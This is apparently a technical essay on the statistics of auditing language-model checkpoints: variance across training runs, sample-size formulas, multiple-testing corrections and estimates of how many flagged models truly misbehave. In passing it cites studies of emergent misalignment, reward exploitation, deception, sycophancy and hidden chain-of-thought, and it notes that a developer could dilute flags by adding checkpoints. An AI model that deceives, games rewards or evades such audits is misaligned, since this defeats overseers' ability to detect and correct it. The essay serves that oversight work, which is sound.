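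Five unchanged repeats of one configuration matched bit for bit, so the differences came from rounding and not from some other uncontrolled step. Running the same seed on another type of graphics processor changed the admission rate from 78.7% to 20.4%. Publishing a seed is therefore not enough to let others reproduce a model, and an auditor who finds a bad run can't assume that its seed would produce the same behavior on other hardware.

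Runs can also diverge late. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random numbers used to generate later answers. The ten continuations ended with admission rates from 11.2% to 88.0%. This was the widest range in eight such experiments, four of which tracked a neutral codeword instead of admissions. The median standard deviation across the eight was 10 points. When the researchers branched the same run at step 240, 60 steps before the end, the final admission rates still ranged from 17.7% to 53.0%.

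The rank correlation between runs at step 150 and the same runs at step 300 was only 0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.56. It should have been high if the runs' behavior had settled early. The standard deviation between runs also grew, from 6.1 points at step 15 to 13.9 at step 150 and 18.5 at step 300.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation belongs to the run as a whole, meaning the part that two checkpoints of the same run have in common. If 0.14 is treated as an ordinary correlation, the shared variance is 0.14 × 13.9 × 18.5, or about 36 squared points, roughly a tenth of the variance at step 300. At the upper end of the interval, the share would be about two-fifths. So most of the difference between the finished models was probably specific to the checkpoint, at least when the comparison is with a checkpoint 150 steps earlier. Checkpoints closer together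 are presumably more alike.

Step 300 is not a natural end point either. In three of the small Qwen runs that continued to step 600, the rate of admitting failure fell to 3.9%, 0% and 0%. Rates across five runs of the 7B model still ranged from 0% to 91.8% at that step. The researchers therefore claim only that the behavior is hard to reproduce after a fixed amount of training.

### Why one behavior varies more than another

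The reward strongly encouraged the models to solve problems but did not encourage them to keep admitting failure. To test whether this difference in incentive mattered more than the subject of the behavior, the researchers trained models on examples in which a random half contained a meaningless phrase, "Thanks for the question." The starting model used the phrase in 49% of its responses. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs.

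They then tied the same phrase to a cue. Each prompt ended with one of two markers, and the training examples contained the phrase after one marker and never after the other. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150. At step 300, 19 still did, and the other followed it 99.3% of the time. A clear rule in the training data made the phrase almost perfectly reproducible, even though the phrase still did not affect the reward. This suggests auditors should expect the most variation between runs in behaviors that the recipe does not specify.

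A developer can also limit how much such behaviors vary between runs. In a further experiment, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, applied only to wrong answers in a valid format. The standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points. (The unpenalized figure was 18.5 above. It changed because the researchers sampled the same 20 models again, and the small difference shows that measurement error was small.) The average admission rate did not clearly change, but the solve rate fell by 6 points. Slower learning explains part of the drop in standard deviation, since the unpenalized runs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points at step 150, when they solved about as many problems as the penalized runs did at the end.

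For the 7B model, the penalty reduced the standard deviation from 28.1 to 9.0 points across 19 pairs of runs, while the solve rate rose by 7 points. Because the penalty preserves the starting model's behavior, it would presumably preserve misbehavior too.

Other misbehavior can also depend on the run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs of each of several recipes for fine-tuning small models. In the most extreme case, a harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the seed. Fine-tuning still made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the increase in harmfulness was a trait of the recipes even where its size depended on the run.

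In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), some runs of the same model started to misbehave several hundred steps after others, and some never did within the 2,000 steps of training. The average over the runs rises smoothly, but no single run follows that curve. A checkpoint that looks clean at step 1,000 may come from a run that will misbehave later or from one that never will.

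### Which level matters for which decision

The 20 retrainings can be used to answer three different questions, each with a different uncertainty. These 95% intervals are approximate and apply only to the 20 test problems.

| Question | Answer | What would narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the most forthcoming of the 20 models admit failure? | 87–94% | More answers from that model |
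| How often do models from this recipe admit failure on average? | 54–71% | More runs |
| How often will the next model from this recipe admit failure? | 23–100% | A less variable recipe |

A decision to release a model is about one checkpoint. Users will get that exact file, so it does not matter whether its behavior is typical of the recipe, and the only relevant uncertainty is measurement error. The developer should spend the testing budget on more prompts and a better judge. But the test has to use the final file, because another 60 steps of training could produce a quite different model, as happened in the continuations from step 240.

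A claim about a training method, such as "this data makes models deceptive", is about the recipe's average, so the unit of analysis is the run. In the invented recipe above, five runs with 500 responses each give a standard error of 1.1 points. Pooling the 2,500 responses as if they came from one model would understate it as 0.4 points.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that learn to exploit flaws in their reward, includes both kinds of analysis. Its main error bars pool the test results from all runs in a condition, which the paper acknowledges can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, it reduces each run to a single score and applies a permutation test, which measures how often a random regrouping of the runs would produce a difference as large as the observed one. The main comparisons gave a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with four or five runs per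 condition, because nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in only 126 ways. With three runs in each of two groups, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% level however large the difference is.

Predicting the next run is the hardest of the three. More runs let us estimate the recipe's average more precisely, but the next run will still differ from that average because of its own run and checkpoint effects. The prediction matters whenever the deployed model comes from a new run, such as when a company retrains its model every month or a service trains one for each customer.

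Choi and colleagues argue that reporting the average is wrong in such cases. They trained detectors of false answers 2,124 times under 36 recipes and set a minimum score of 0.70. One recipe averaged 0.884, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below the minimum, several near the level of guessing. Of the 27 recipes whose average met the minimum, 15 fell below it in more than a tenth of their runs.

One proposal is to count how many training runs fail. If each run of a recipe fails with probability ε, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − ε)^N. To show with 90% confidence that a recipe fails less than 10% of the time, a developer needs 22 runs without a failure, since 0.9^22 is just under 0.10. Ruling out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out a 1% rate with 99% confidence takes 459. Five runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is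 below 37%, with 90% confidence.

A run could count as failed if its misbehavior rate exceeds an agreed limit. The count of failed runs would be valid only for the exact recipe, including its data. One recipe that Choi and colleagues tested had no failures in 59 runs, but when they applied the same procedure to a related task, 20 of 29 runs failed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compares two reward schemes for training a model to decide when to speak in a conversation. The schemes scored 0.520 and 0.549, but runs of the same scheme with different seeds differed by about as much, so the paper treats the two as indistinguishable. More runs might have separated the schemes, and a standard formula estimates how many runs a comparison needs.

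Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives it as

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²,

where n is the number of runs of each recipe, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the difference between the recipe averages. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, for a test that looks for differences in both directions. The 0.84 sets the power, the probability that the test detects a real difference of size Δ, at 80%. In Verma's own experiments σ was about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points then takes 16 runs of each recipe, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99.

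The arithmetic is right, but at 80% power the comparison misses a real difference of the stated size one time in five. That may be tolerable when testing whether a new method improves a model, but it is less so when testing whether the method makes a model deceptive. Raising the power to 90% increases the requirement to 22 runs for a 5-point difference and 132 for a 2-point difference. The formula also assumes that σ is known. An ordinary t-test has to estimate it from the runs, which raises the requirement for 5 points at 80% power from 16 to 17.

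One caption in Verma's book calls a 5-point gain "defensible" with three runs, which contradicts the formula. With three runs of each recipe, a t-test would detect a true 5-point difference only about 16% of the time.

The value of σ matters more than any of these refinements, because n grows with its square. It has to be the standard deviation between separate runs. The variation between checkpoints of one run, or between repeated tests of one checkpoint, answers a different question, as Verma also warns. And a value measured on accuracy may be far too small for misbehavior, as the Countdown experiments show when their standard deviations go into the formula:

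| What the researcher compares | σ, in points | Runs per recipe to detect 5 points | Runs per recipe to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown solve rate | 4.7 | 14 | 87 |
| Scores in Verma's experiments | 5.0 | 16 | 99 |
| Admissions of failure, with the penalty | 8.9 | 50 | 311 |
| Admissions of failure, without it | 18.5 | 215 | 1,344 |

Few developers could afford 215 runs of even a small model. With 14 runs of each recipe, a researcher could detect a 20-point difference in admissions, but a smaller difference would be weak evidence that the recipes differ. Halving σ cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter, so a recipe with less variation is cheaper to study.

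Researchers usually estimate σ from a few pilot runs of the existing recipe. This is risky because, with five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to almost 3 times the estimate, and the new recipe may be more variable than the old one. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) checked a similar formula by training each of four recipes ten times. The standard deviation of the model's prediction error was 0.011 bits per byte of text for the unchanged recipe, 0.035 and 0.045 for the recipes with one change, and 0.112 for the recipe with both changes. The final standard error was 3.6 times what the formula gave using the spread of an unchanged recipe.

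When the two recipes have different spreads, the sum of their variances replaces 2σ² in the formula. If the old recipe has a standard deviation of 5 points and the new one 10, detecting a 5-point difference takes 40 runs of each, compared with 16 if both standard deviations were 5.

Developers will often want to show that a change to the recipe does not increase misbehavior. Finding no significant difference does not show this, because a comparison with only two or three runs would miss most real differences. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance, and claiming equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. They applied this test, with a margin of 0.01, to an earlier comparison of two training methods whose accuracy differed by less than 0.006. With two runs of each method, the test had about a 3%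 chance of confirming equivalence. Even if the methods were exactly equal, it would take 12 runs of each to raise that chance to 80%.

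## How strict should the test be when hundreds of models are tested at once?

The usual 5% significance level limits the chance of a false flag in a single test. The auditor applied it separately to each of 200 checkpoints, 190 of which were harmless, and more than 99.9% of such screens will produce at least one false flag. A correction for multiple testing requires stronger evidence for each flag, and how much stronger depends on the kind of error the auditor wants to limit.

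The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag in the screen. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, where a screen with no flags counts as zero. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the false discovery rate because controlling the family-wise error rate is often stricter than researchers need. One false flag affects the overall conclusion much less among 50 flags than among two. If every checkpoint is harmless, the two rates are equal, because every flag is then false and a single one makes the false share 100%.

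An auditor who plans to publicly accuse one company's model of deception should limit the family-wise error rate. An auditor who is only choosing checkpoints to retest is usually better off limiting the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening for new drugs, where too many false leads would burden the next stage of testing.

### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 checkpoints, the limit for each p-value is 0.05/200, or 0.00025. Each harmless checkpoint then has at most a 0.025% chance of being flagged, so the chance of any false flag among the 200 is at most 5%. A checkpoint needs at least 23 bad responses to be flagged, which gives a p-value of 0.00024987, just under the limit. But a checkpoint with a true rate of 5% averages 25 bad responses, and 31% of such checkpoints will have fewer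 than 23 and be missed.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) relaxes this while keeping the chance of flagging any harmless checkpoint at or below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values and flags the checkpoint with the smallest if it is at most 0.05/200. The auditor then compares the second smallest with 0.05/199, the third with 0.05/198, and so on until one fails. At most the 10 worse checkpoints can be flagged before the first harmless one, so the limit for that harmless checkpoint is at most 0.05/190. The chance that any of the 190 harmless checkpoints has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

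Holm's method helps most when many of the effects are real. In Holm's illustration, six of ten effects are real and two of those are moderate in size. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's method detects both 57% of the time. In the checkpoint screen, Holm's method makes no difference because 118 checkpoints would have to be flagged before a count of 22 could qualify. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which tested methods of auditing language models on data with planted effects, found that the two corrections flagged almost the same cases. But they can disagree in small families of tests. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one option fails under Bonferroni but passes under Holm's method after six others have passed.

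The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level q. The auditor again sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, then finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m,

and flags the k checkpoints with the smallest p-values. With q at 5%, the limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and so on up to 0.05. Suppose eight checkpoints have 21 or more bad responses. A count of 21 has a p-value of 0.0014, which is below the eighth limit of 0.002, so all eight receive flags. A count of 20 has a p-value of 0.0031, so it could qualify only if at least 13 checkpoints reached it, and that rarely happens here.

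| Correction | Bad responses needed | Expected false flags | Worse checkpoints missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 5% | usually 21 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Holm | 23 | 0.05 | 3.1 |
| Bonferroni | 23 | 0.05 | 3.1 |

These figures assume independent tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's false discovery rate is below its guaranteed maximum here, partly because the counts are whole numbers and partly because the procedure allows for all 200 checkpoints being harmless. Later methods estimate the share of harmless checkpoints and relax the limits accordingly.

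Alignment researchers already use this procedure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment, in 23 combinations of model and seed. Seven combinations were significant before correction, and the paper reports six after correction. But all seven seem to remain significant based on the p-values in the paper's table, since the seventh smallest is 0.010, below its limit of 7 × 0.05/23, or 0.015. Whether the correct count is six or seven, only two models showed the effect with both seeds.

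Large effects are more likely than small ones to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of whether lying and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) share internal mechanisms, tested 18 combinations of model and method, and 14 remained significant after correction. Outside alignment, Gong and Wen's *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) ran 60 tests of how changes to a prompt relate to performance. Chance alone would make about three of them significant without correction. Eleven were significant before correction and only two afterwards. Gong and Wen report the other patterns as exploratory.

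### When the results are related

Checkpoints from one run share most of their training and usually answer the same prompts, so an unusually difficult set of prompts can make many harmless checkpoints score badly together.

Bonferroni and Holm's method limit the probability of at least one false flag however the results are related, because that probability can never exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. But they may be much stricter than necessary. Two hundred copies of one model that give identical answers amount to a single test, yet Bonferroni would still divide the significance threshold by 200. Bootstrap methods can measure this overlap and make the test less strict accordingly.

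Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result only for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to tests with a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high score for one harmless checkpoint must not make high scores for the others less likely. Checkpoints tested on the same prompts or compared with the same reference model should normally meet this condition. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this extension to identify documents that a model may have trained on, because its p-values all depend on one shared set of calibration data.

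The guarantee covers the average false share over many screens, and a single screen can be far from that average. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 190 harmless checkpoints in a screen always get the same number of bad responses as each other. In about 95% of screens, that number is below 16 and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags none of them, but in the other 5% it flags all 190. The average false share is still about 4.5%, which is within the guarantee, but the average number of false flags is 8.9, the same as with no correction. An auditor who finds forty flags from one training run should therefore consider whether a single accident explains them all.

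Some comparisons fall outside the theorem. An auditor might test whether each checkpoint is worse than the one before it. If checkpoint B scores badly by chance, the step from A to B looks worse and the step from B to C looks better, so neighboring tests are negatively related. For such cases Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure works under any dependence if q is first divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

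For 200 tests this sum is 5.9, so a q of 5% shrinks to 0.85%. In the running example the threshold rises to 23 or sometimes 24 bad responses, and the auditor misses 3.2 of the 10 worse checkpoints. That is slightly more than with Bonferroni, which also works under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee. When only a few of many tests have real effects, there is little reason to prefer the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction to Bonferroni.

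### Which tests count as one family?

All these methods depend on m, the number of tests in the family. If the auditor tests 200 checkpoints for six behaviors with two sets of 500 prompts each, there are 2,400 tests. Looking at the results twice, after 250 prompts and again after 500, would double that. With 2,400 tests and the same 2% baseline throughout, Bonferroni requires 26 bad responses out of 500 to flag a checkpoint. If a checkpoint's rate rose to 5% for one behavior on one prompt set, Bonferroni would miss it more than half the time. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would usually require 24 bad responses and miss about four in ten such checkpoints.

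*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives a practical rule for which tests to correct together as a family: "tests among which one could have chosen a winner". Nadaf compared several ways of preventing emergent misalignment and applied Holm's method across them because any of them might have turned out best. Nadaf did not correct the study's main comparison, between two training datasets, because it was fixed in advance. By the same rule, a developer who commits to one release candidate before testing needs no correction for the 199 other checkpoints. But if the developer would switch to another checkpoint after a bad result, the tests of those candidates form a family.

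Researchers have argued for decades about how strict to be when running many tests at once. In 1979 Needleman and colleagues compared children with higher and lower exposure to lead on 35 measures, which they divided into three groups. Critics objected that the correction for multiple testing should cover all 35 together. When Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalyzed the results with a method that limits the family-wise error rate, six measures were significant if they corrected each group separately and only two if they corrected all 35 together. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, nine were significant either way.

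The agreement was partly luck, but the false discovery rate is generally less sensitive to how researchers divide their tests. If they keep the rate below 5% within each of several large families, the combined rate will also be roughly within 5%, unless some families contain no real effects. An auditor could therefore treat each behavior as its own family. However, a behavior that no checkpoint shows would still have up to a 5% chance of producing a false flag, and these chances add up over many behaviors.

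It matters when researchers choose the family of tests to correct together. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) corrects 24 tests first as one family and then separately for each claim. One comparison of seeds between a larger and a smaller model, with a p-value of 0.0029, is significant only under the second correction. The paper discloses that it defined the smaller families after seeing the first result, and it treats them as secondary. Without that disclosure, readers could not have known about the stricter analysis.

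### Tests that nobody reports

The guarantee no longer holds if the auditor leaves tests out of the count. Suppose the auditor screens all 200 checkpoints but writes up only the 20 with the most bad responses, and applies Bonferroni as if there had been 20 tests. The threshold drops from 23 to 21, and the chance of at least one false flag rises from under 5% to 23%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does worse on the same 20 checkpoints, with more than a third of its flags false on average, even though q is still 5%.

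An auditor may also try several judges, wordings or prompt sets and report only the one that shows the clearest problem. Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, reported misaligned answers on 20% of samples for eight selected questions and on 6% for 48 questions they had registered beforehand. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the gap arose because Betley and colleagues picked the eight for showing interesting behavior. Readers can compare the two rates because the original paper gave both; if it had given only the 20%, no later correction could have recovered the 6%.

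### Checkpoints that arrive one by one

During training, a developer may want to act on each checkpoint before the next one exists, but rerunning the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure after every new result can reverse earlier decisions. For example, adding 200 more harmless checkpoints to the running example usually raises the threshold from 21 to 22 bad responses, so checkpoints with exactly 21 lose their flags.

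Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review procedures that set each test's limit using only past results. The simplest, alpha-spending, divides the 5% chance of any false alarm across a possibly endless series of tests. The limit for test t could be, for example, 0.05/(t × (t + 1)), since these limits add up to 0.05. The first checkpoint would then need 18 bad responses to be flagged, and the 200th would need 29. A checkpoint whose true rate of bad responses is 5% reaches 29 only 23% of the time.

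In alpha-investing, each test uses up some of the error allowance and each flag restores some, so testing can continue indefinitely as long as real problems keep appearing. A related method called LOND multiplies each limit in a fixed schedule by one more than the number of flags so far. With the schedule above and nine earlier flags, the 200th checkpoint would need 27 bad responses to be flagged instead of 29.

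These methods work well when discoveries keep coming, but a training run may produce a hundred clean checkpoints before anything goes wrong. By then the limits will have become strict, when the developer most needs a sensitive test. A developer who knows roughly how many checkpoints to expect can keep the limits from tightening by dividing the 5% equally among them in advance.

Dependence between test results is a problem here too. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) proves that two popular versions of alpha-investing still limit the false discovery rate if the dependence is positive and local, which roughly means that only nearby tests are related. Neighboring checkpoints may meet this condition if each batch gets new prompts. If all checkpoints answer the same prompts, even the first and last are related, and LOND may be safer because *Online error control for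 platform trials* (2022) lists it as valid for positively dependent p-values.

Repeatedly testing one checkpoint is a separate problem. An auditor might check the p-value after every response and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking this way will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. They replace the p-value with the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis in a fair game. They use this method to find groups of inputs on which a model fails, but its simplest version also works for a checkpoint.

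Suppose the gambler bets that the misbehavior rate is 5% rather than 2%. Each bad response multiplies the gambler's money by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and each acceptable response multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. For a harmless checkpoint, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.97, which is 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount on such a checkpoint is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. A checkpoint with a true rate of 5% gets there after roughly 200 prompts on average. To apply Bonferroni to 200 checkpoints, the auditor raises the target to 4,000 times the starting amount, which takes somewhat more than 500 prompts. Clearly bad checkpoints reach the target sooner, so the auditor can stop testing them early and use the remaining prompts on doubtful ones.

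### Should a first safety screen use a correction at all?

An auditor could reasonably skip the correction, because a false flag leads to a retest, while a missed checkpoint might reach users. If each retest takes 5,000 prompts, an auditor who makes no correction retests about 19 checkpoints, using 94,000 responses, almost as many as the original screen. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%, the auditor retests about eight or nine, using 42,000 responses. The extra 51,000 responses would catch, on average, 1.6 more of the 10 worse checkpoints. That is worthwhile if an AI judge labels the responses for a few cents each. If each response is a long transcript that an expert has to read, the auditor may not be able to retest 19 checkpoints.

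The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also makes each checkpoint's result depend on the others. Adding 200 harmless checkpoints raised the level of evidence needed to flag any checkpoint, so a developer could make flags less likely by adding early checkpoints that nobody suspects. This is a serious weakness for an outside audit, so the auditor, not the developer, should decide which checkpoints to include.

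Supporters of correction can reply that q need not be 5%. Benjamini and Yekutieli say that q may be higher than the usual significance levels when screening for further research. At 30%, the threshold in the running example is usually 18 bad responses. The auditor can expect about 12 flags, three of them false, and will miss about one worse checkpoint in every two screens. A team able to run a dozen retests could choose this level before seeing the results.

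The two sides disagree less than it seems. In this screen, using no correction gives about the same threshold as a q of 50%. If all the checkpoints were harmless, however, the auditor would still get about nine flags every time with no correction, whereas with a q of 50% at least half of such screens would produce none. The reply seems right for most screens, provided that q reflects how harmful a miss would be. An auditor looking for a rare but catastrophic behavior could reasonably retest after a single bad response. A threshold that directly weighs the harm of a miss against the burden of a false alarm would suit that auditor better than any fixed false discovery rate.

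Whatever the level, a correction cannot show that the unflagged checkpoints are safe. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which corrects 16 tests with both Holm's method and Benjamini-Hochberg, warns against reading its own non-significant results that way. In their search for the latest "safe" checkpoint, Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if its difference from a control has an uncorrected p-value of at least 0.05. Correcting the p-values or testing with fewer prompts would have let more checkpoints pass. An equivalence test, which Knopov and Shvai recommend for comparing recipes, avoids this problem because using fewer prompts makes a checkpoint harder to clear.

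## How many of the flagged models really misbehave more than the baseline?

A correction for multiple testing limits the false flags an auditor should expect, but it does not estimate how many flags in a finished screen are false. In the running example, about 9 of the 19 uncorrected flags are false. Calculating that figure requires knowing that 190 of the 200 checkpoints are harmless. A real auditor would not know the number of harmless checkpoints but can estimate it, mostly from the checkpoints with unremarkable results.

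### Reading the flat part of the histogram

If a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Skilled funds, which have positive alpha, and unskilled funds, which have negative alpha, mostly have p-values near 0. A histogram of all the p-values is therefore tall on the left and, if the tests are sensitive enough, flat on the right, where almost every fund has zero alpha. The height of the flat part shows how many funds have zero alpha, including those with p-values near 0.

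As a formula, the estimated share of zero-alpha funds is

π0 = W(λ) / (M × (1 − λ)),

where M is the number of funds, λ is a point in the flat part, and W(λ) is the number of p-values above λ. The statisticians Schweder and Spjøtvoll proposed this estimator in 1982, and Storey made it part of a method for estimating false discovery rates in 2002. Barras and colleagues brought it to fund research. In their illustration λ is 0.6, and 30% of the p-values lie above it. If every fund had zero alpha, 40% would, so the estimate is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. Setting λ at 0.5 gives much the same answer.

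The next step is to subtract the expected share of lucky funds from each tail. In a two-sided test at significance level γ, a zero-alpha fund has a γ/2 chance of looking skilled and the same chance of looking unskilled, so the expected share of lucky funds is π0 × γ/2. In the illustration, γ is 10% and 5.6% of funds look skilled. Subtracting the 3.75% expected to be lucky gives an estimate of 1.85% with real skill. The true share is 2%, but the test misses about one skilled fund in eleven.

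Earlier researchers had in effect assumed a value for π0, which was 100% in Jensen's calculation and zero for those who simply counted the significant funds.

### Results for 2,076 funds

Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 American stock funds, using monthly returns after fees from 1975 to 2006. They estimated that 75.4% of the funds had zero alpha, 24.0% were unskilled (a negative alpha) and 0.6% were skilled. The 0.6% estimate has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

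| Funds that test as significant | Share of all funds | Expected from chance | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive alpha, γ = 5% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Positive alpha, γ = 20% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Negative alpha, γ = 5% | 11.7% | 1.9% | 9.8% |
| Negative alpha, γ = 20% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 18.2% |

At the 20% significance level, 170 funds looked skilled, but luck alone could explain nearly all of them. By contrast, about seven in ten of the funds that looked unskilled at that level really were unskilled, as were about five in six of those that looked unskilled at the 5% level.

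In the table, raising the test's significance level from 5% to 20% nearly doubles the number of truly unskilled funds it finds, so many of these funds have only mildly bad records. Skilled funds showed the opposite pattern when Barras and colleagues split the data into five-year records. They estimated that 2.4% of these records reflected skill, and a test at the 10% level already found almost all of them.

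### What if the tests are too weak?

The formula assumes that practically every p-value above λ belongs to a zero-alpha fund. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argue that fund returns are too noisy for this. Even with 384 months of returns, the most that any fund in the data had, the standard error of a typical alpha is about 0.115% a month, so a true alpha of 2% a year is about 1.4 standard errors. A fund with that alpha has a p-value above 0.5 about 20% of the time. The formula divides this share by 0.5, so it counts about 40% of such funds as zero-alpha.

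The average fund had only about 180 months of returns. In simulations with records of realistic length, the method put 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% into the zero-alpha group. It also put 90% of funds with alphas of 1% and about 30% of funds with alphas of 3.5% into that group.

Adding more funds does not remove the bias, just as weighing more people on a biased scale does not correct their average weight. Longer records help, but slowly. Even two hundred years of returns were not enough when the true alphas were 1%. In one set of simulations, the usual 95% confidence intervals never contained the true shares for about half of the fund populations, so they do not reveal the bias either.

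Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou also find a contradiction in the original results, which estimate that 75% of funds have zero alpha after fees. Fees average about 1% a year, so at least 75% of funds should have positive alpha before fees. But when the same method is applied to returns before fees, it finds that only about 10% do.

In a reply, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replicated the critics' results, then showed that other reasonable parameter choices make the bias considerably smaller. Using data up to 2018, they estimated the chance of misclassifying a fund with an alpha of 2% at 32% instead of 65%. They also accepted that anyone using the method in finance should first examine how the data arise, especially in small samples.

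The reply weakens the critics' numbers more than their argument. Missing a third of the funds with an alpha of 2% is still a large error, and returns from after 2006 don't correct an estimate made without them. Weak tests push π0 upward, so it seems safest to read 75.4% as roughly an upper limit on the share of zero-alpha funds. A fund study by Tuzov and Viens also found very low power, and concluded that the sample might contain outperforming funds that the tests missed.

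### Applying the estimate to 200 checkpoints

The fund studies do not cover AI models, so the calculations below apply their method to the invented screen. These calculations use exact probabilities, which give the average result over many simulated screens.

The first attempt estimates that 111% of the checkpoints are harmless, which is impossible. About 111 of the 200 checkpoints have one-sided p-values above 0.5, and the formula divides that count by the 100 expected if all 200 were harmless.

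This happens because bad responses come in whole numbers. A checkpoint with 10 bad responses has a p-value of 0.543, one with 11 has a p-value of 0.417, and no checkpoint can have a value in between. A harmless checkpoint has 10 or fewer bad responses 58% of the time, so its p-value exceeds 0.5 more often than the formula assumes. The problem can get worse when misbehavior is rarer. With a baseline of 0.2% and 500 prompts per checkpoint, the estimated share of harmless checkpoints would average 147% if all of them were harmless. *Improved null proportion estimators for multiple discrete tests with plug-in FDR control* (Meah and Döhler, 2023) reports a median estimate of 160% in simulations of 500 tests with no real effects, each comparing two groups of 25.

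Capping the estimate at 100% would only hide the problem. In the running example, the average estimate would stay at or above 100% until nearly 30 of the 200 checkpoints were clearly misbehaving.

*Multiple testing with discrete data* (Chen, Doerge and Heyse, 2014) separates the bias caused by lumpy p-values from the bias caused by weak tests. Correcting the second would require knowing how the real effects are distributed, but setting λ to a p-value that the test can produce removes the first. The paper's estimator averages over up to 100 such values of λ. In one example where the true share was 80%, it gave 82%, while the standard formula with λ at 0.5 gave 100%.

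For the checkpoints, the auditor can set λ to 0.417, the p-value for 11 bad responses. The chance that a harmless checkpoint's p-value exceeds λ is then exactly 1 − λ, or 0.583, so the estimate becomes 111/(200 × 0.583), or 95%, which is correct.

Meah and Döhler describe three other remedies:

- Rescaling keeps λ where it is but divides by the actual chance that a harmless model's p-value exceeds it.
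- A method related to mid-p-values (a mid-p-value is halfway between a p-value and the next smaller possible one) divides up the lump that contains λ. With λ at 0.5, each checkpoint with exactly 10 bad responses counts as about a third of a checkpoint.
- Randomized p-values spread each lump out with random numbers, and the auditor averages the estimate over many draws so that it does not depend on one of them.

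Meah and Döhler found that all three estimates performed about equally well in simulations. They also proved that, if the tests are independent, an auditor can safely use any of these estimates to make the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure less strict.

#### How precise is the answer?

With π0 at 95%, the expected number of false flags is 0.95 × 200 × 0.047, or 8.9. An average screen has about 19 flags, so about 10 of them should be real.

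The estimate of π0 has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, so the share of misbehaving checkpoints could be anywhere from zero to about 16%. An error of 5.8 points changes the expected number of false flags by only about half a flag. The actual number of false flags also varies by chance around its expected value, which is a bigger source of error. With both sources of error included, the estimate of 10 real flags is uncertain by about six in either direction.

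Assuming that every checkpoint is harmless, as Jensen did with funds, would give 9.4 expected false flags instead of 8.9, so estimating π0 is barely worthwhile when misbehavior is this rare. If 80 of the 200 checkpoints misbehaved, the expected number of false flags would be 5.6, and assuming 9.4 would be a more serious mistake.

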